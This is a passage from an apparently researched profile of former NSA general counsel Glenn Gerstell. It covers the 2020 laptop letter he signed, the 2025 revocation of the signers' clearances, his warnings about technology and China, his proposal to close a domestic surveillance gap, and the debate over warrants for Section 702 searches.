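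Several signers told National Review that they stood by the letter even after the federal investigation of Hunter Biden became public, though they disagreed about whether the emails were disinformation. Another signer told NBC that they had all been private citizens at the time. Kevin Carroll, a lawyer for one signer, argued that Russia's interference in 2016 had made their suspicions reasonable and that retired intelligence officials were as entitled as retired diplomats or military officers to give an opinion, right or wrong.

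They did have that right, and they were open about their lack of evidence. But the letter got attention because of the positions its signers had held, and they did not tell readers that its organizer had been talking to the Biden campaign, which would have helped people judge it. Gerstell signed as a former NSA general counsel and had not been an analyst of Russian operations, so his name probably added more prestige than expertise. There is no sign that he helped write the letter, and it is not known whether he was aware of Morell's conversations with Blinken.

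### The order to revoke clearances

Within hours of returning to office on January 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against the signers. *Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference* (2025), published in the Federal Register, names 50 people and orders the director of national intelligence to revoke their security clearances. Gerstell is 18th on the list, which also includes the 48 other surviving signers and John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, whom Trump accused of putting sensitive information in a memoir.

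In the order, Trump alleged that the signers had coordinated with the Biden campaign to discredit the laptop story, had "falsely suggested" that it was part of a Russian disinformation campaign, and had used the prestige of the intelligence agencies to manipulate an election. He did not mention that they had said they had no evidence of Russian involvement. He also alleged that several signers had clearances and contracts with the CIA when the letter came out, but did not name them. The order gave the director 90 days to report on any further misconduct connected with the letter and recommend discipline.

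Carroll replied that federal clearance guidelines gave no grounds for revoking a clearance over a publicly expressed opinion. Former officials pointed out that more than 200 retired military officers had endorsed Trump in an open letter in 2020 and kept their clearances. A White House spokesman answered that the signers had abused their former positions to "sell a public relations fraud to the American people".

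Mark Zaid, who represented eight signers, questioned the procedure. A Clinton-era executive order entitles people found ineligible for a clearance to a detailed explanation, and agencies normally investigate before revoking one. Zaid promised to sue for any client who wanted to challenge Trump's order (Tucker, 2025, *Trump moves to revoke clearances of ex-intel officials who signed letter*). Such a case would have been difficult because presidents have broad authority over clearances and courts are reluctant to interfere.

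It is not publicly known whether Gerstell still had an active clearance. His place on the list doesn't show that he did, because the order covered "any current or active clearances" without saying who had one, and Zaid believed that many of the signers did not. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she had revoked the signers' clearances. If Gerstell had one, losing it would have kept him out of classified consulting, but his public work did not depend on it. He had another CSIS event less than two months later.

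Investigations connected with the laptop and Trump's other complaints about the intelligence agencies continued in 2026. In September, a Florida grand jury subpoenaed former CIA director John Brennan, who had also signed the letter, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). The investigation concerns whether former law enforcement and intelligence officials conspired against Trump, a much broader question than the letter.

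On October 23, the Justice Department charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with lying to Congress in 2023 about their roles in investigating the laptop. Floris's lawyers called the charges false and political, according to ABC News' *2 ex-FBI officials charged with making false statements about Hunter Biden's laptop* (2026). Neither Floris nor Benavides had signed the letter. No public report links Gerstell to their case or to the Florida investigation.

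## What has he argued about surveillance law, China and new technology?

Gerstell set out many of his later themes while he was still at the NSA, in *I Work for N.S.A. We Cannot Afford to Lose the Digital Revolution* (2019), an unusually long essay for the New York Times. The essay opens in the agency's operations center, where officers keep watch around the clock. He wrote that they might have half an hour's warning if North Korea fired a missile at Los Angeles, but would learn of a cyberattack that brought down the power grid only when it happened.

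### The 2019 essay

The first of Gerstell's four warnings was that technology would change faster than the government could adapt. Cars had been around for some 70 years before serious safety features became mandatory, but Americans were already arguing over foreign propaganda on Facebook about a dozen years after the site became popular.

He also predicted constant cyber conflict. About 40 countries could carry out cyberattacks at the time, and he expected the tools to spread to every other country and to ordinary criminals. No country had found a way to stop another's attacks. He thought the situation would improve mainly through better defenses, and that this might take a decade.

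His third warning was that private companies would soon know far more about people than any government could. They had also overtaken the government in much of computing. Gerstell wanted them to do more to protect their own networks, with help from the national security agencies, and to share data with the government under "appropriate safeguards".

His last warning, which he called perhaps the most ominous, was that lies spread online would weaken trust in government and other institutions. The intelligence agencies would then find it harder to get public funding and cooperation from allies, which would make the other three problems worse. He also testified to Congress about information warfare in April 2021. CSIS lists the testimony as "Technology and Information Warfare: The Competition for Influence and the DOD".

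Gerstell discussed AI mostly as part of the first warning. He thought the agencies would have to rely heavily on it to make sense of the data they collected. But he expected the argument over rules for AI to be even harder to settle than the long one over electronic surveillance and the Fourth Amendment, because AI would play a part in decisions about almost every aspect of people's lives. If people misused it or did not fully understand it, it could have "nefarious and corrupting results".

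He also worried about how adversaries might use AI, and said US agencies were poorly placed to understand this. One danger was data poisoning, in which an enemy feeds false information to an AI system to corrupt or defeat it. Another was autonomous weapons. Leaders might go to war more readily if they were risking machines instead of soldiers, or machines might fight each other in conflicts short of war. Gerstell raised these as questions and proposed no rules.

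Emails published by the privacy group EPIC show that a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence sent the essay to colleagues the day after it appeared. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, replied that he was impressed and that "a lot of this applies to us".

Others wondered why the NSA had allowed its lawyer to publish it. In *NSA on the Future of National Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the author more remarkable than the contents and asked whether the agency was trying to build support for a new law or a budget request. He quoted the journalist Charlie Warzel, who took it as a plea for money. Gerstell did write that the roughly $60 billion a year spent on intelligence might have to rise significantly, but he also called it "futile" to think the country could spend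 its way to success.

Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, wrote a more detailed reply, *The NSA General Counsel's Proposal for a Moonshot* (2019). She agreed with Gerstell about the danger and thought that private companies could never hold off a determined, capable foreign state alone. But she rejected what she took to be his solution, giving the NSA a larger role in protecting private networks.

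Landau argued that the United States had already settled that question. In 1965 it gave a civilian agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the job of setting computer security standards for the parts of government outside national security. Congress confirmed the choice in 1987 over the NSA's objections. Companies around the world came to use NIST's standards, partly because it was neither a regulator nor an intelligence agency. Landau thought NIST needed a bigger budget, and that NSA involvement could hurt American companies' sales abroad because Snowden's disclosures had made people distrust the agency.

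Gerstell asked what privacy still meant when Amazon and Google knew so much about everyone, and wanted to "recalibrate" the balance between government and business. But Landau pointed out that the same fact could justify stronger protection against the government, as Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor had suggested.

Landau read more into the essay than Gerstell had written. Gerstell said he was not calling for greater surveillance powers and only asked whether American companies would accept something like Britain's system, in which a national security agency helps protect businesses. But Landau's suspicion about where the argument was heading was reasonable, because Gerstell proposed a new surveillance power 18 months later.

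### China and TikTok

Gerstell's concern about companies was closely tied to China, which he described in the essay as the first adversary to pose an "existential" economic threat to the United States since America became a global power. He argued that the Chinese government and Chinese businesses worked toward the same national goals, while American companies were largely free to pursue their own interests. He wanted laws that would let American companies and the government cooperate more, but rejected China's practice of gathering its citizens' data in a central government databank.

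He also saw a weakness in how the United States screened foreign investment. A federal committee reviews deals in sensitive industries, but Chinese investors could avoid its review by backing start-ups with access to important technology. They could also reach the same technology by working in university laboratories.

He has made most of his later comments on China to reporters. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Shortly before the deadline in January 2025, Gerstell said it was up to Apple and Google whether to keep TikTok in their app stores, according to a CNBC headline that CSIS lists. Four days later he appeared in a Washington Post article about how the app could be banned but still operating.

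In *FISA Section 702 Isn't Broken* (2026), Gerstell thought Congress should examine whether recent laws really prevented China from getting Americans' personal information from data brokers, the companies that collect and sell it. He also wanted Congress to consider the implications of the US government's own ability to buy this information, and to deal with both questions separately from Section 702.

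### The surveillance gap

Shortly before he left the NSA, Gerstell said American surveillance law had become a scheme "I doubt anyone would come up with in the face of today's threats", as Eversden reported in *Here are the NSA general counsel's cybersecurity warnings* (2020). Soon afterwards, he responded to a large cyberattack by explaining what he would change.

Hackers, probably from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The update went to 18,000 organizations, including nine federal agencies. The hackers explored government and company networks from March 2020 until December, when the security firm FireEye discovered that it had been hacked too. The hackers had rented servers in the United States, so, as Gerstell explained in Michigan Public's *After A Major Hack, U.S. Looks To Fix A Cyber 'Blind Spot'*, anyone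 checking an infected computer would have seen it communicating with another American computer, which wouldn't have looked suspicious.

The NSA is not allowed to monitor computers inside the United States unless they belong to the military. If it follows a foreign hacker's traffic to an American server, it has to stop there and pass the case to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. An FBI agent who wants to look inside the server must prepare a sworn statement and an application, get them approved by a supervisor and the bureau's lawyers, and send them to the FISA court. By then the hacker may have erased the evidence and moved to another machine.

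FISA has a faster emergency procedure that lets the FBI begin surveillance without a court order and continue for up to seven days. But the FBI still needs probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and Gerstell said this made the procedure almost useless against hackers. He knew of no case in which the FBI had used it for this kind of investigation.

He gave an example in Zero Day's *Mind the Gap*. Suppose the NSA sees a large amount of data going from a computer in the United States to one in Europe, and a large amount going from there to St. Petersburg. It may suspect that Russia is stealing the data, but suspicion is not probable cause, and it doesn't know what the data is or who controls the American computer. Gerstell said that if the government could examine the computer at once, it could find out "within hours" instead of several days.

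Gerstell proposed allowing this without a warrant, under strict limits. Investigators could look only at one internet address, for no more than 72 hours. They would have to delete the data after a set time, and could use it only to determine whether foreign hackers were using the computer. The FBI, Homeland Security or a joint center could do the work instead of the NSA, and the PCLOB would watch for abuse. In a Politico article that April, he seems to have allowed an exception to the limit on use. The Washington Times (2021) reported that under his plan the government would delete anything it found that did not include evidence of a federal crime, which suggests that prosecutors could use such evidence.

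Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the idea in an article, arguing that the government should fix its own security first. She noted that its main system for detecting attacks on federal networks was designed to recognize known malicious software, so it could not spot the SolarWinds code. Government auditors had pointed out this weakness in 2016. She also argued that intelligence agencies had repeatedly stretched vague surveillance laws in secret. She described Gerstell's plan as a power for the NSA to "comb through domestic networks", which is much broader than inspecting one address for three days.

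Senator Ron Wyden asked why the seven-day power wasn't enough and why the country should abandon a long-standing agreement that the NSA should stick to foreign intelligence. Gerstell had an answer to the first question, and his answer to the second was that another agency could do the work. But Wyden pointed out that the government had failed to catch the hackers who broke into nine federal agencies, where it already had authority to monitor everything.

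The best argument against using SolarWinds to justify the proposal is that the hackers hid their traffic by keeping it inside the United States, while Gerstell's example begins with the NSA noticing suspicious traffic abroad. Without such a lead, investigators would not have known which address to inspect.

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, worried that the suspicious computer might turn out to belong to, say, a presidential campaign, which the government would then be monitoring without a warrant. Gerstell's limits would reduce the harm but could not rule out such a case. Alperovitch preferred to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, as President Trump had ordered in his last days in office. Hackers who could no longer rent American servers would have to use foreign ones, which the NSA could break into freely. But Zero Day noted that this would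 burden small companies and would not stop hackers from taking over a verified customer's server.

An expert on the FISA court, speaking anonymously to Zero Day, agreed with Gerstell that the ordinary process was slow but said his proposal was an attempt to get around probable cause. That is accurate, and Gerstell made little effort to hide it. He was asking Congress to decide that a brief look at one computer justified an exception to that requirement.

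The agencies did not take up the idea that spring. General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director, described the same gap to Congress but said he was not seeking new powers for the agency. The Biden administration preferred to improve information sharing with companies. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was disappointed and said she would not accept leaving "blind spots".

### Should the FBI need a warrant?

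For years, Gerstell has also argued against requiring the FBI to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for an American's communications. He made the case at length in *Why a Warrant Requirement for 702 Searches Will Do More Harm Than Good* (2024), two months before the law was due to expire.

He first argued that the FBI sees only a small part of the data. In 2022 it received the communications of about 7,900 foreign targets, or 3 percent of the total, all relevant to full national security investigations. Most searches for Americans found nothing. When a search found something, the computer first showed only the number and type of contacts, and the agent had to meet further requirements to read the messages. Even then, the agent could see only messages to or from a target, or messages between foreigners that mentioned the American.

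Gerstell also argued that a search was not surveillance, because the government had already collected the messages lawfully. He thought getting a warrant would take too long. If foreign criminals locked a hospital's computers and demanded a ransom, the FBI might need to search within hours to see whether they planned to attack other hospitals. Agents would also rarely have enough evidence to show probable cause early in an investigation.

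In 2023, the PCLOB's majority proposed a compromise under which the FBI could run a search but would need the FISA court's approval to read the results. The court would apply the existing standard, that the search was likely to find foreign intelligence. Gerstell called this "mostly privacy theater" because a judge would be very unlikely to reject the FBI's sworn statement. He may have been right about such a low standard, but the argument fits poorly with his 2017 speech, in which he insisted that the court was not a rubber stamp.

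The House rejected a warrant requirement in 2024 by a single vote. Congress instead renewed the law for two years with new rules for the FBI. A lawyer or supervisor had to approve each search for an American in advance, agents had to record their reasons, and the Justice Department had to audit every search. The 2024 act also created a commission to study further changes, and the House minority leader appointed Gerstell to it. By April 2026, some of the other appointments were overdue and the commission still had no money to begin work.

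That month, Gerstell argued that the new rules were working. The FBI had reported about 119,000 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,000 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. He attributed the whole 94 percent drop to the 2024 act, but more than half of the drop came before Congress passed it.

The numbers may also be incomplete. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches* (2026), Justice Department lawyers discovered in 2024 that FBI agents were using a filtering tool to search the data without the required approvals or records. The FBI stopped using it, but the FISA court reportedly found another such tool in March 2026. Gerstell did not mention the first tool when he wrote that no serious abuse had come to light since the reforms. His claim that the rules had worked was too confident.

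The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, makes the strongest case for a warrant. It cites past FBI searches for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and several members of Congress. Gerstell acknowledged that the FBI had abused its authority in the past but thought stricter approvals and audits were a better remedy. The Brennan Center argues that the FBI shouldn't approve its own searches.

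The center also answered his point about who is in the data. Gerstell had written of Americans in contact with "Islamic State recruiters, Chinese spies" and other targets. The center replied that an American may deal with a target for business or personal reasons without knowing that the government is interested in that person. Gerstell conceded in 2026 that the number of Americans affected is unknown.

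In February 2024 Gerstell could say that no court had required a warrant for these searches. But that December, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government should have obtained one before searching for a man's communications in 2011. Gerstell replied that this was the only such ruling, that it was on appeal, and that the FISA court had rejected a warrant requirement at least four times.

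Brennan Center lawyers disputed this way of counting in Just Security's *Myths and Facts About Section 702 Backdoor Searches*, a reply to George Croner, another opponent of a warrant. The FISA court usually hears only from the government. All four judges in the ordinary appeals courts who had considered the question thought a search needed its own Fourth Amendment review, separate from the original collection. Requiring that review does not mean every search needs a warrant, and the New York judge thought some would qualify for an exception. Gerstell had treated the question as nearly settled, but it is still open.

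The two sides largely agree that a warrant requirement would stop many early searches. Gerstell gave the example of a dead terrorist whose phone contains an American number for somebody called "Joe". The FBI would want to read any messages between them, but a name in a contact list isn't probable cause. It isn't an emergency either, so an exception for urgent cases wouldn't help. The Brennan Center lawyers call stopping such searches "a feature of the reform, not a bug", because they think the FBI should first gather evidence by less intrusive means.

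"Joe" is a better example than the hospital, because a hospital under attack could consent to a search, as victims have often done, while asking Joe for consent would alert him. But the FBI could check whether he had been in contact with other targets, since the leading proposals allow searches that don't reveal what messages say. It could also get phone records or other information about him, much as it used a national security letter to identify Zazi. Whether that would be enough depends on how often reading the messages has been decisive, and there is little public evidence on that. The PCLOB's staff reported in 2026 that searches for Americans had helped stop "a number of threats" since 2023. The Brennan Center said the government had cited only a handful of useful cases and could probably have obtained a warrant or used an exception in each.

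Gerstell has also debated the issue with Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national security work, at a Federalist Society event.

### Where Section 702 stands

Gerstell wanted Congress to renew the law unchanged before it expired on April 20, 2026. Congress postponed the deadline, but the law lapsed on June 12, partly because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

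The surveillance continued because the law's transition rules keep existing court orders valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally have to go back to getting separate court orders for its targets, who numbered almost 350,000 in 2025.

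In November, Republican Senator Mike Rounds said he hoped to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Democrats had just won both chambers. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. EFF's Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, opposed using the defense bill. Congress had not renewed the law by December 4, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).
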